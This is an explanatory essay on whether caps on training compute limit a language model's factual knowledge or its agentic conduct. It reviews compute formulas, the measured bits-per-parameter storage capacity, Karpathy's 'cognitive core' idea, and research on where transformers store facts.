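# How Training Compute Limits What a Language Model Knows, and Whether It Limits How the Model Acts

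## Facts, skills and training compute

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it on trillions of these pieces and adjust its parameters, which are the numbers that determine its predictions. Parameter counts range from about a billion in small models to around a trillion in large ones. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication.

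Proposals to permit only tool-like AI, meaning systems that carry out set tasks without pursuing goals of their own, often rely for enforcement on a compute cap, a rule that forbids training above a stated number of FLOP. The cap works only if a model trained below it cannot become a capable agent, meaning a model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to results. But there is a serious argument that the cap would mostly limit the facts a model knows.

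### How developers train a model

The pieces of text are tokens, short strings of characters from a fixed list. Meta's Llama 3 models use a list of 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that a token covers 3.94 characters of English on average. During pretraining, the network assigns each token on the list a probability of coming next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts each parameter slightly in the direction that makes that token more likely. Meta's final mix of training text was roughly half general knowledge, a quarter mathematics and reasoning, 17% code and 8% text in other languages.

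A pretrained model continues text, and post-training teaches it to follow instructions. Meta post-trained Llama 3 in several rounds, using examples of good answers and human preferences between answers. It also added tool use at this stage and saw strong gains in coding and reasoning. In a review of 2025 quoted by Simon Willison (2025), Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards the major new stage of that year. The model attempts puzzles in mathematics or code, a program checks the results, and training reinforces whatever worked. Models trained this way start to break problems into intermediate steps without anyone showing them how.

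Distillation means training a model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. In *Can small AI models think as well as large ones?*, Sean Goedecke explains why it works so well. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "one plus one is five". Ordinary pretraining penalises the model as heavily for predicting the digit 5 as for predicting "sausage", because only the exact next token counts. A teacher model provides its probabilities for every possible token, so the student gets far more information from each token of text, including which wrong answers are nearly right.

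Models also differ in how many of their parameters they use on each token. A dense model uses all of them. A mixture-of-experts model divides much of the network into blocks called experts, and a small routing component sends each token through only a few of them. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling-Small* (2026) describes a model with 276 billion parameters, of which 12 billion are active on any one token. Meta kept Llama 3 dense to make training more stable.

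### Counting the operations

A short formula gives the training compute of most models to within a few percent:

C = 6 × N × D

N is the number of active parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 comes from *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the network does two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working backwards through the network to find how each parameter should change takes about twice as many operations, which adds four more. The formula leaves out the part of the work that grows with the length of text the model can look back over. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, that omission comes to about 4%, based on putting Meta's figures for the network into Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula.

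Meta trained the 405-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying the parameter count by the token count and then by six gives 3.79 × 10^25 FLOP, close to Meta's own figure of 3.8 × 10^25.

The formula suits pretraining best. Reinforcement learning also uses compute to generate all the attempts, including the failed ones, and a developer who does a lot of it has to count that compute separately.

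Training compute, C, depends on the product of model size and the amount of training text, so a developer can use the same number of FLOP to train a large model on less text or a small one on more. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that most of any extra compute should go into size, with ten times the compute calling for a model about five times larger. Meta later estimated that the increase should be split almost evenly between size and text, so that ten times the compute means about three times the parameters. For its own budget, Meta's fit gave an optimum of 402 billion parameters and 16.55 trillion tokens, close to what it chose. Meta trained the smaller Llama 3 models for much longer than the optimum because small models are cheaper to run.

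Mixture-of-experts models get much more out of a given compute budget. *UberWeb* (2026), a paper on training data for multilingual models, includes estimates by the same formula for several open models, two of which are useful to compare with Meta's.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 |
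| Trinity Large | 400 billion | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 |

Trinity Large has nearly as many parameters as Meta's model and was trained on slightly more text, with about 3.5% of the compute. It took less compute to train than Qwen3-8B, which is a fiftieth of its size. If parameters that are inactive on most tokens store facts as well as frequently used ones do, then a developer under a compute cap can add storage with far less compute than dense models suggest.

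### What a fact takes up

To work out how much knowledge a model can hold, *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) treats a fact as a name, an attribute and a value, such as (USA, capital, Washington D.C.), and measures it in bits. One bit settles a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

Suppose a club was founded in one of the 500 years from 1500 to 1999, all equally likely. Asking whether the year is before 1750 leaves 250 candidates, and the next such question leaves 125. Nine questions are enough to identify the year, because nine halvings can distinguish 2^9 = 512 possibilities. The exact amount of information is log2(500), or about 8.97 bits. Unless something else about the club reveals the year, any memory that stores it in fewer than nine bits must confuse some years with others.

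Real facts are rarely spread so evenly, and a model can use the unevenness to store them in fewer bits. Suppose half of all clubs date from one known stretch of 32 years and the rest are spread evenly over the other 468. The average number of bits needed per club is then the entropy of that distribution, the sum of −p × log2(p) over all the years, where p is the probability of each year. This is about 7.9 bits. A model that has learned the pattern saves about one bit per club. It cannot save more, because no code for the years can have an average length below the entropy.

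Allen-Zhu and Li used invented people in their experiments, which makes the information about each person easy to calculate. Each person has one of 67,200 possible birth dates, 200 birth cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. The base-2 logarithms of these numbers add up to just under 47 bits per person. The biographies also give the city where each person works, which is always the city of the employer's headquarters. A model that has stored the 263 headquarters once can work out that city for everybody, so it needs no further bits per person. Factual knowledge in the strict sense consists of particular facts that, like the birth dates, cannot be worked out from other facts.

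Long addition is at the opposite extreme from a birth date. A child who learns the hundred sums of two single digits, and how to carry, can add any two numbers. That rule replaces a list of the sums of all pairs of ten-digit numbers, which would have roughly 10^20 entries. Each new sum needs no extra storage, whereas each new club needs another nine bits. Procedural skill is knowledge of the same kind as long addition, a reusable way of doing something, such as proving, planning or debugging.

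Some evidence suggests that language models learn facts and skills differently. *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and Bae, 2024) searched 2.5 billion tokens of pretraining text for the documents that influenced the answers of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. For factual questions, the influential documents were mostly different from one question to the next. For questions that required the same kind of mathematical reasoning, the same documents tended to be influential across questions, and many of them demonstrated a method in formulae or code. The study tested only three simple kinds of mathematical reasoning, and it traced the influence of training texts, so it doesn't show how many parameters a method takes up.

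Training text also mixes facts with methods. A worked chemistry problem, for example, can teach both how to set up the calculation and the compound's melting point. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) calls this "knowledge-reasoning entanglement" and tests a way around it by training models on abstract, structured data with no real-world content before training them on ordinary text. This first stage improved later training on language, code and mathematics. So models can learn at least some skills before they learn facts, though all of these models later trained on ordinary text too.

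### Compute, knowledge and conduct

One can argue from these points that training compute limits what a model knows but not how it acts.

Training compute limits how many facts a model can store because it limits N and D together, and each parameter holds only a few bits. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) collects estimates of about 2 and about 3.6 bits per parameter. At those rates, one founding year takes up between 2.5 and 4.5 parameters, and a model with no room left can store a new fact only by losing an old one.

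The argument about conduct is looser. Its premise is that planning, debugging and using tools are more like long addition than like a list of founding years. If so, a small model has room for these skills, distillation and post-training can add them with little compute, and the model can look up the facts it lacks. The claim that training compute does not bound conduct makes sense only if it means that compute stops being the main limit well below any level at which a government would plausibly cap it. Taken literally, the claim is too strong, since a network of a thousand parameters cannot plan.

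Karpathy holds a close version of this view, which he calls the "cognitive core". He posted about the idea, for models of a few billion parameters, on 27 June 2025, according to Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core*. He gave his reasons that October in an interview, Dwarkesh Patel's *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He argued that pretraining does two unrelated things. It fills the network with knowledge, and it builds the internal machinery for solving problems and for learning from the text in front of the model. He wants to keep the machinery and remove much of the knowledge, leaving an entity that "contains the algorithms". He suspects that the knowledge does harm, because agents rely on what they remember and cope badly with situations that the internet does not cover.

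When Patel asked how large such a core would have to be, Karpathy guessed that "cognitive cores that are very good at even a billion parameters" were possible. He was imagining a conversation with such a model in twenty years' time. Patel thought the guess was too high. He said a 20-billion-parameter model from OpenAI already outperformed the original GPT-4, which he put at more than a trillion parameters, and he saw no reason for models to stop shrinking. Karpathy replied that today's models are large mainly because internet text is so poor, and that most of the work of compressing it is memorization. Better data would allow a much smaller model. He would still keep some knowledge in the model, because a model that has to look everything up cannot think in its head.

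Karpathy also expects the small model to learn from a much better one. In an earlier post, from July 2024, which Willison reproduced, he argued that models must get larger before they can get smaller, because it takes a strong model to turn raw text into good training material. A cap that stopped anyone from training the strong model might therefore also limit how well small models act. How much this matters depends on whether existing models are good enough to teach them.

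*A Technique of Pure Reason*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, made much the same forecast a few weeks before Karpathy's post. It predicts a shift towards models that know less and reason relatively better, with search and other tools supplying the rest. The forecast starts from the belief that most of a model's parameters store facts, which the essay describes as common but does not support with a measurement. The essay says that nobody yet knows how to train a capable model that is not also a great memoriser, and suggests reinforcement learning and distillation among the possible routes.

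Karpathy and the essay both predict what developers will find worthwhile to build. Their predictions don't show what a developer could build under a legal limit, and the essay concedes in a footnote that progress will probably come more from added compute than from design changes.

Goedecke likes the idea of a cognitive core but doubts that it will fully work. He points out that people learn techniques from concrete examples and only later apply them more generally, so a model without the examples may lose the technique as well. He also cites interpretability research at Anthropic which found that larger models form broader abstractions. When asked about dogs, a small model activates only its pattern for "dog", while a large one also activates recognisable patterns for "animal" and "pet". If good planning depends on such abstractions, and they fit only in a large network, then a cap would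 restrict conduct through the same N that restricts knowledge.

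## How many bits a parameter can hold

The estimates of 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter come from experiments on artificial data. Nobody can say exactly how many bits of fact a web page contains, so the researchers trained models on data whose information content they could calculate. Allen-Zhu and Li used invented biographies, and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) used random strings of tokens. *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) used real records and counted facts rather than bits. In all three experiments, capacity grew in proportion to the number of parameters. The constants are less certain because they depend on what the model has to store, how often it sees each item and which parameters the researchers count.

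### Invented biographies

Allen-Zhu and Li had to work out how many bits their data contained and how many of those bits a trained model had absorbed. They calculate the first number for a general kind of dataset. It has N names from a pool of N0 possible names, and every name has K attributes. The value of an attribute consists of C chunks, each chunk comes from a list of D possible strings, and each string is L tokens long, with T possible tokens at each place. A full description of the data takes at most about

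N × log2(N0/N) + N × K × C × log2(D) + K × D × log2(T^L/D) bits.

The first term is the number of bits needed to store which names occur. The second is the number needed to store the values, just as a founding year takes nine bits. The third is the number needed to store the lists, such as the names of the 300 universities, which the model has to learn once however many people there are.

The second number comes from a counting argument. Suppose a model has perfectly memorized the founding years of N clubs, with 500 possible years for each. There are 500^N possible sets of years. Each set requires different parameters, because two copies of a network with identical parameters give identical answers. The parameters therefore need at least 500^N possible settings, which takes N × log2(500) bits, or 8.97 bits per club. This holds for any network design and any training method.

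A model with imperfect recall has learned less, but the argument still works if we subtract the model's errors. If the model gives the correct year a probability of one half for every club, it is one bit short on each, so it must hold at least 7.97 bits per club. Allen-Zhu and Li's Theorem 3.2 does this for all three terms together, reducing each by the model's error on it. For a perfect model, the minimum matches the maximum in the formula above apart from small terms, so there is little doubt about how much the model contains.

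The argument requires random data because, if the dataset were fixed in advance, a designer could build it into the network's structure and the model could reproduce it with no adjustable parameters.

In the biographies, each person's attributes total 46.6 bits, and a randomly chosen pronoun adds one more, which makes 47.6. Names come from a pool of 160 million. The dataset has 10 million people, so one possible name in 16 occurs, and the formula adds log2(16) = 4 bits per person. The total is 51.6 bits per person, or 516 million bits for everyone. At 2 bits per parameter, storing the dataset takes about 258 million parameters.

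The model that Allen-Zhu and Li trained on data about 10 million people has 20 layers and a width of 1,024 (the number of values that represent each token inside the network). Based on the layer sizes in their paper, it has about 255 million parameters. They chose it because it is right at the limit.

The experiments covered models with the architecture of GPT-2, an older OpenAI model, that had between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The training data described between 10,000 and 10 million people, and each fact appeared 1,000 times. For every dataset, the best models held at least 2 bits per parameter, and no model held more than 2.3. Models large enough to need only 1.8 bits per parameter learned their datasets almost perfectly. The peak also stayed at or above 2 bits per parameter in a more abstract version of the dataset, where the number of attributes ranged from 1 to 50 and the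 number of possible strings per chunk ranged from 10 to 10,000.

Models can also use these bits to answer questions. A model can memorize a text word for word and still fail to answer a question about it, so Allen-Zhu and Li gave each model further training on questions and answers about half of the people in the biographies, then asked it about the other half. Most models could answer nearly everything they had memorized, and only those right at the limit lost accuracy, by a factor of about 1.2. The biographies used 50 possible sentence templates for each attribute. This variety matters because, in Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier experiments, models could recite biographies with a single fixed wording but answer almost no questions about them.

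### Repetition, rounding and architecture

The figure of 2 bits per parameter depends on 1,000 exposures per fact, where an exposure is one appearance of the fact during training, in any wording. With 100 exposures, Allen-Zhu and Li's best models held about 1 bit per parameter. Storing the facts about the 10 million people would then take about 516 million parameters instead of 258 million.

Architecture made almost no difference after 1,000 exposures. After 100, GPT-2 stored 1.3 times as much as models of the LLaMA and Mistral designs, which are closer to current practice. Tests that changed one component at a time traced most of the gap to gated layers, a variant of the network's feed-forward part that trains less stably. The details of the design therefore seem to affect how quickly a network approaches its storage limit, but have little effect on the limit itself.

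Developers often shrink a trained model by rounding its parameters, which is called quantization. Training typically uses 16 bits per parameter. Rounding to 8 bits (int8) caused no loss of knowledge, even in models already at the limit of 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. These models were therefore using a quarter of the theoretical maximum, since an 8-bit number can hold at most 8 bits of information. Rounding to 4 bits (int4) cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter. The 4-bit model also holds less knowledge for its file size, about 0.18 bits per bit of storage compared with 0.25 for the 8-bit model. Allen-Zhu and Li tested only one rounding package and suggest that rounding during training might work better.

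### Random strings

The biographies measure facts, whereas Morris and colleagues set out to measure everything a model retains about its training data. They consider it unreliable to test for memorization in the usual way, by trying to get the model to reproduce a text, because a model that can do arithmetic will answer "What is 2^100?" correctly without having seen the question.

They therefore split the retained information into generalization, which is what the model has learned about the process that produces the data, and unintended memorization, which is what it has kept about the particular examples. Let X be the data, M the trained model and R a reference model that represents the true process. H(X) is the entropy of the data, and H(X | M) is the uncertainty that remains once one has M. In this notation:

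- total memorization = H(X) − H(X | M)
- unintended memorization = H(X | R) − H(X | R, M)

These definitions describe averages over many possible datasets, but in practice there is one dataset and one model. Morris and colleagues therefore replace entropy with the length of a compressed file. Arithmetic coding can turn any model into a compressor that uses about −log2(p) bits to encode an event to which the model gives probability p. If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a paragraph and the trained model needs 150, the method counts 50 bits as memorized. If the trained model needs more than 200 bits, the method counts zero.

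Random strings have no general pattern, so everything a model learns from them is memorization. Each token came from a list of 2,048 equally likely tokens, so a token contains 11 bits and a string of 64 tokens contains 704. If a trained model gives every correct token a probability of one half, encoding the string with the model's predictions takes 64 bits, so the model must hold the other 640.

"How much do language models memorize?" trained models of 1 to 8 layers, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, for a million steps on datasets of increasing size. The models memorized small datasets completely. Beyond a certain dataset size, the total number of memorized bits stopped growing, and that plateau is the model's capacity. Capacity averaged 3.51 bits per parameter across the models, ranging from 2.9 to 3.9. Training in 32-bit instead of 16-bit precision raised the average only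 to 3.83, an increase of less than 10%.

One figure caption in the paper gives a model with 6.86 million parameters a capacity of 23.9 MB. The unit should be megabits, which makes the capacity about 3 megabytes. A capacity of 23.9 megabytes would be nearly 28 bits per parameter, which is impossible because each parameter has only 16, and the paper's table lists 25.1 million bits for a model of that size. Fewer than 36,000 of the random strings are enough to fill the model.

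The abstract mentions models of up to 1.5 billion parameters, but the paper uses the largest ones to test a formula, not to measure capacity directly. The formula uses the ratio of capacity to data to predict how well an outsider can tell whether a given text was in the training set. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it predicted scores of 55, 75 and 95 on three datasets, where 50 means guessing, and the observed scores were 55, 71 and 96. This is indirect support for extending the capacity estimate to larger models.

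### What happens on real text

Morris and colleagues then repeated the experiment with short, deduplicated passages from a large collection of web text. As the dataset grew, unintended memorization rose until the model reached its capacity, then fell. Their explanation is that a model with no room left for individual passages has to share information between them, and generalization consists of learning patterns that hold across many passages.

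The models' ability to reproduce training text changed in the same way. When the dataset was very small, a model could complete any training passage from its first 32 tokens. With large datasets, the success rate fell until it equalled the rate for passages the model had never seen, so the remaining successes came from good prediction. The individual passages that a model at capacity did memorize were unusual. In a model with 20 million parameters, trained mostly on English, 17 of the 20 most memorized passages contained text in other languages, such as Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew.

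The method counts information as memorized only if the reference model lacks it. For web text, the reference model was trained on much more of the same text. If both models have learned that Paris is the capital of France, that fact counts as generalization. Memorization and generalization therefore don't correspond to facts and skills. The experiment doesn't show that models lose facts as the data grows, or how they divide their capacity between facts and skills.

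There is also evidence that models can generalize before they run out of room to memorize, which is encouraging for the comparison between facts and skills. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as hours do on a clock. Some models had more than enough capacity to memorize every training example, yet they learned the rule straight away. Larger models memorized the examples first and learned the rule later. The outcome roughly matched which of the two processes was quicker for a model of that size.

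### Real records

Lu and colleagues worked mainly with a table of 10 million Chinese companies from a commercial data firm. It has 22 fields, including founding date, legal representative and longitude. A model had to produce the exact value when given a company's name and a field. Lu and colleagues defined the model's capacity as the largest set of facts of which it could recall at least 95%.

The models tested had 30 million to 500 million parameters. Much of a small model's size is its embedding table, which holds one row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary. With this table left out of the count, capacity rose linearly with size. A line fitted to models with up to 38 million non-embedding parameters also predicted the capacity of one with 308 million.

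The effect of training time was different. Capacity C followed the curve

C = C* − a × exp(−b × E)

where E is the number of epochs, or passes through the data, C* is the limit, and a and b are constants. Below about 35 epochs, the models could hardly recall any set of facts to the required standard. Capacity then rose steeply and levelled off at around 1,000 epochs. As a check, the authors gave a model 10% more facts than its estimated limit, and it still failed after 3,000 epochs.

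Lu and colleagues also ran the size experiment on Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts stored as triples such as (SpaceX, CEO, Elon Musk). They estimated that a model would need 1 trillion parameters, excluding the embedding table, to memorize all of it in 100 epochs, or about 67 parameters per fact.

This estimate implies a much lower capacity than 2 bits per parameter. Even if an average triple carried 20 bits, the model would be storing only 0.3 bits per parameter. Part of the reason is that training ran for only 100 epochs, whereas capacity on the company data levelled off at 1,000. The estimate also extrapolates from 308 million parameters to more than 3,000 times that number. The authors conclude that storing all public facts in a model is close to implausible with ordinary pretraining. Their experiments support that conclusion but don't establish the figure of 1,000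 billion parameters precisely.

In their other experiments, facts that could be derived from other facts often took up capacity anyway. A model that had to learn both a company's registration number and, in reverse, which company has a given number recalled no more than when the two sets of facts were unrelated. The same happened with the longitudes of two companies and the difference between them. A model saved capacity only in simple cases, such as a company's type and the numerical code for that type. Derivable facts may therefore take up more of a model's capacity than information theory requires.

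However, a model can guess some facts it has never seen. If a company's name includes the name of a region, the model can often roughly guess the company's longitude. It can also guess that an investment company probably has more capital than a fruit shop. These guesses reduce the number of bits the model needs to store, as an uneven distribution of founding years does.

Learning new facts can overwrite old ones. A model that had learned the longitudes of companies and then trained only on who wrote which books could no longer recall any of the longitudes. Skills also take up room. Another model was trained on 200,000 facts together with 200,000 examples of a language task, either judging whether one sentence follows from another or telling favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. It recalled fewer facts than a model that learned only the facts, and it did slightly worse on the language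 task as well. The model was very small, though, with about 1.3 million parameters outside the embedding table. After 1,000 epochs it may also have memorized many of the language examples, so the experiment doesn't show how much room the skill itself takes up.

### The dispute over proportional growth

In *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) dispute that the number of facts a model can hold grows linearly with its parameters. They argue that earlier researchers trained for too short a time and tuned their training settings too little. They looked for the smallest one-layer model that could memorize a set of random triples perfectly, with up to 40,000 exposures per fact and an automated search for the best settings. Across 11 datasets of 45 to 49,920 facts, the required width grew only with the logarithm of the number of facts, and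 a statistical test rejected both a linear relationship and a power law. They conclude that language models may be able to hold substantially more than earlier estimates suggest.

This result applies only to the parameters outside the embedding table. In these experiments every person, place or thing is a single token with its own row in the table, and the vocabulary grows with the number of facts. If the result applied to all of a model's parameters, a modest increase in size would allow an enormous increase in knowledge, and a cap on training compute would hardly limit knowledge.

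N random facts, each with n possible answers, contain N × log2(n) bits. The number of parameters outside the table grows only with the square of log(N), so for large N they cannot hold that much, and the table must hold much of the information. If the vocabulary grows in proportion to the number of facts, the whole model, including its table, and the information in the data both grow roughly as N × log(N). The results of Basareh and colleagues are therefore compatible with a fixed number of bits per parameter. An ordinary language model can't grow its table this way, because its vocabulary is fixed (128,000 tokens for Llama 3) and it spells out most names in several tokens.

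Basareh and colleagues cite a proof by Kajitsuka and Sato that about √N parameters are enough to memorize N facts. By that estimate, about 1,000 parameters could memorize a million yes-or-no facts. But a million random yes-or-no answers contain a million bits, so each parameter would have to hold about 1,000 bits on average, and in practice developers use 16 or 32 bits per parameter. *Analyzing the Power of Chain of Thought through Memorization Capabilities* (2025), however, contains a proof for a different setting that some sets of N items require a number of parameters roughly proportional to N, even if the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers.

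Basareh and colleagues rightly note that all the measured capacities are minimums, since a longer run or better settings might have stored more. Their results on derivable facts differ from those of Lu and colleagues. When the data contained symmetric relations, in which each fact also holds in reverse, or facts that follow from two others, Basareh and colleagues' models used the regularity and needed less room. Those models were trained on single tokens in a fixed format, whereas Lu and colleagues used real names in sentences. Neither experiment settles how much room derivable facts take up in a model trained on ordinary text.

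### Why the figures differ

The experiments that yield a figure per parameter differ in several respects at once.

| Source | What the model had to store | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen-Zhu and Li | Attributes of invented people | 1 million to 500 million parameters | About 2 bits per parameter after 1,000 exposures, about 1 after 100 |
| Morris and colleagues | Strings of random tokens | 100,000 to 20 million parameters | About 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter |
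| Lu and colleagues | Wikidata triples | Up to 500 million parameters | About 67 parameters per fact after 100 epochs |
| Song and Ye | Random labels for four-token inputs | Two-layer models | About 0.8 bits per parameter |

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* summarizes the evidence as 2 to 4 bits per parameter, but the last row falls well below that range. Song and Ye followed the method of Morris and colleagues and got less than a quarter of their 3.6 bits, so that figure does not hold for every small transformer. Song and Ye's models predicted a single label after each short input, while those of Morris and colleagues predicted every token in a string. Song and Ye's networks also used gated layers, which slowed learning in the biography experiments. Either difference may have contributed to the lower result.

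The gap between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter has several possible causes, the most obvious being a difference in what counts as stored information. The biographies test whether a model can connect a name with a date or an employer, and the 2-bit figure includes only the names and values. The model also uses some capacity to store the surrounding sentences and to answer in a new format. With random strings it needs to do neither, and every bit that helps it predict the next token counts.

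Training time may also explain the difference between the two estimates. Morris and colleagues trained for a million steps with 2,048 strings in each. If the dataset was just large enough to fill their model of 6.86 million parameters, each string would have appeared more than 50,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li showed their model each biography 1,000 times, which they believe is enough because longer training seemed unlikely to add much.

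Song and Ye's measurements suggest why training time matters so much near the limit. In their small models, memorizing a dataset took about 12 × e^(11.1 × f) epochs, where f is the share of the model's capacity that the data takes up. This gives about 37 epochs at a tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at half. The formula was fitted only to tiny models that were up to about half full, but it shows how an experimenter who stops training early can underestimate capacity by a wide margin.

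Numerical precision explains little of a parameter's capacity. Morris and colleagues found that capacity differed by 0.3 bits per parameter between 16-bit and 32-bit training. In the biography experiments, rounding parameters to 8 bits did not reduce the knowledge stored.

None of these conditions resembles pretraining on web text, where some facts appear millions of times and others once, and where the model also has to learn grammar, style and several languages with the same parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li found that mixing in large amounts of text about rarely repeated people sharply reduced what their models learned about everyone else. The tested models were also small. The largest had about 500 million parameters, and Llama 3.1 405B has about 800 times as many. So 2 bits per parameter is better used as a rough ceiling on the usable facts in a web-trained model than as a forecast of what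 it will know. Better training methods might raise the ceiling, since none of the experiments proves that 2 bits is the most a network can hold.

### Could seven billion parameters hold Wikipedia?

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude from their figure of 2 bits per parameter that a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which they say is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and all English textbooks combined. If they are right, storing more knowledge would hardly be a reason to build a larger model.

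Unlike the capacity, the size of the world's textbook knowledge does not follow from their experiments. They count 4.5 billion words in the English Wikipedia as of February 2024. For textbooks, they add up the catalogues of three large publishers, arrive at no more than 100,000 books, and assume 160,000 words in each, which makes 16 billion words. They "believe" the combined 20.5 billion words contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which requires an average of less than 0.7 bits per word.

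The sample biography they print offers a way to check. It has 54 words and carries about 52 bits, including the name, or roughly one bit per word. At that density, Wikipedia contains about 4.5 billion bits, which would fit into 2.3 billion parameters at 2 bits each or 4.5 billion at 1 bit each. Wikipedia and the textbooks together would contain 20.5 billion bits, more than the 14 billion that 7 billion parameters can hold at 2 bits each. The combined claim holds only if textbooks, especially school textbooks, repeat one another a good deal, as the authors expect. Wikipedia alone would fit at up to 3.1 bits per word.

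So the claim about Wikipedia is plausible as a statement about storage. It covers the facts but not their exact wording, which would take far more room. It also assumes that the model sees every fact often enough to learn it. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that a model might see the capital of the United States 1,000 times in one pass through Wikipedia. The founding year of a minor football club may appear only once or twice. To teach the model that year, a developer would have to repeat it in many different wordings, and do the same for every other obscure fact.

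Wikidata is a harder case because it has 15 billion triples and the model can hold only 14 billion bits, less than one per triple. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, the model could hold only 1.7 bits per triple, and a single founding year takes nine. At any of the measured rates, 7 billion parameters would be far too few unless the model could predict most of the database from the rest.

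## Where facts sit inside the network and whether they can be separated from reasoning

Bits per parameter measure how much a network can store, but not where in the network a fact sits. That matters for Karpathy's cognitive core. If facts had their own parameters, a developer could leave those out and keep a smaller model that reasons as well as the original. If they share parameters with reasoning, removing the facts would damage the reasoning too.

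### How a model recalls one fact

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token of its input, called the token's representation, and passes it through a stack of layers, usually a few dozen. Each layer has two parts, and each part adds something to the representation. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens. The feed-forward part then works on each token separately, by computing

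m = W_F × σ(W_I × x)

Here x is the token's representation, W_I and W_F are tables of parameters, and σ is a simple function that mutes weak signals. Each row of W_I acts as a key, because multiplying it by x gives a large number when x contains a certain pattern. Each column of W_F acts as a value, which the layer adds to the representation in proportion to how well its key matched. Mor Geva and colleagues proposed reading feed-forward layers as key-value memories this way in 2021. In the simplest version, a key would match "Beats Music" and its value would make "Apple" more likely as the next word.

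In 2022, Kevin Meng and colleagues used a method called causal tracing to look for where GPT models store facts. They added noise to the model's representation of a fact's subject so that the model could no longer give the right answer. Then they restored one internal state at a time to its value from a run without noise. If the probability of the right answer recovered, that state carried the information. Their results pointed to feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

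How the model gets the fact out again was the question for Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They took about 1,200 prompts such as "Beats Music is owned by" for each of two models, GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters and GPT-J with 6 billion, and used only prompts that the model completed correctly. Recall had three steps:

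1. Early feed-forward layers load the last token of the subject with things related to it. At each layer, the researchers converted this token's representation into a ranking of words and checked the top 50 against Wikipedia passages about the subject. Close to half of them matched in the upper layers. For "Iron Man", the list included "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". The average of the subject's initial token representations, before any layer had worked on them, gave only 4% in GPT-2 and 11.5% in GPT-J.
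2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last token of the prompt. When the researchers stopped the last token from attending to these words, the probability of the model's answer fell by 35% to 45%.
3. Attention in the middle and upper layers moves the matching attribute from the subject to the last token. Blocking this route cut the probability by up to 60%.

Geva and colleagues found that attention extracted the answer this way in about 70% of the predictions. The attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer) often stored pairs of subjects and attributes in their parameters. So even in these two models, the feed-forward layers were not the only store of facts.

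Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran similar tests on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models relied on early feed-forward layers, as the older work predicted. Qwen models, and a DeepSeek model distilled into a Qwen network, relied more on early attention layers. The evidence for this second pattern is somewhat mixed. Restoring the early attention states brought the answer back, but cutting the same layers out of the restored run barely lowered the answer's probability. Choe and colleagues judged the cutting test too weak and instead blocked whole modules, which again pointed to attention. Their main results come from models of only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Still, a developer can't count on finding facts in the same place in every network.

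### Why facts compete for room

*The Cost of Compression* contains a theorem that makes the competition between facts exact. Wang, Xu and Guo (2026), in *The Cost of Compression*, consider N questions, each with K equally likely answers that have nothing to do with one another. A model has seen the answers to M of them and has B bits of memory. Its average error rate E over all the questions is at least

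E ≥ (M/N) × δ*(B/M) + (1 − M/N) × (1 − 1/K)

The second term covers questions whose answers the model never saw and can only guess. In the first term, δ*(r) is the lowest error rate any encoding can reach with r bits per fact. It is zero once r reaches log2(K). With ten possible answers, a fact needs 3.32 bits, so 160 bits hold about 48 facts perfectly. If the model stores 500 facts in the same 160 bits, each gets 0.32 bits, and the model gets at least 65% of them wrong even though it has seen them all.

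Related questions can share memory. If a known rule lets a model answer c questions from one stored fact, the same memory covers c times as many questions. Long addition is the limiting case, because single-digit sums and the rule for carrying are enough to answer every problem.

Wang and colleagues tested both predictions by teaching language models made-up facts, each linking a random name to a digit. They froze each model and trained only a LoRA adapter, a small add-on whose size they varied. With 8,192 facts, Qwen3-8B got 70% of the answers wrong with the smallest adapter and 11% with the largest. Adapter size is only a stand-in for memory, so the experiment doesn't measure memory in bits. In a separate comparison with 8,192 questions, the error rate was 45% when every answer was independent and 9% when ten questions shared each underlying fact.

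However, questions that shared underlying facts still took up substantial capacity. With 28,672 questions that rested on 2,868 underlying facts, the error rate was 56%, worse than for 8,192 independent facts. If the model had stored only the underlying facts and derived the rest, it should have made fewer errors than it did on the independent facts. It either stored some derived answers separately or didn't fully learn the rule that connects them. This agrees with what Lu and colleagues found for derivable facts about companies.

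### Removing the directions that memorized text depends on

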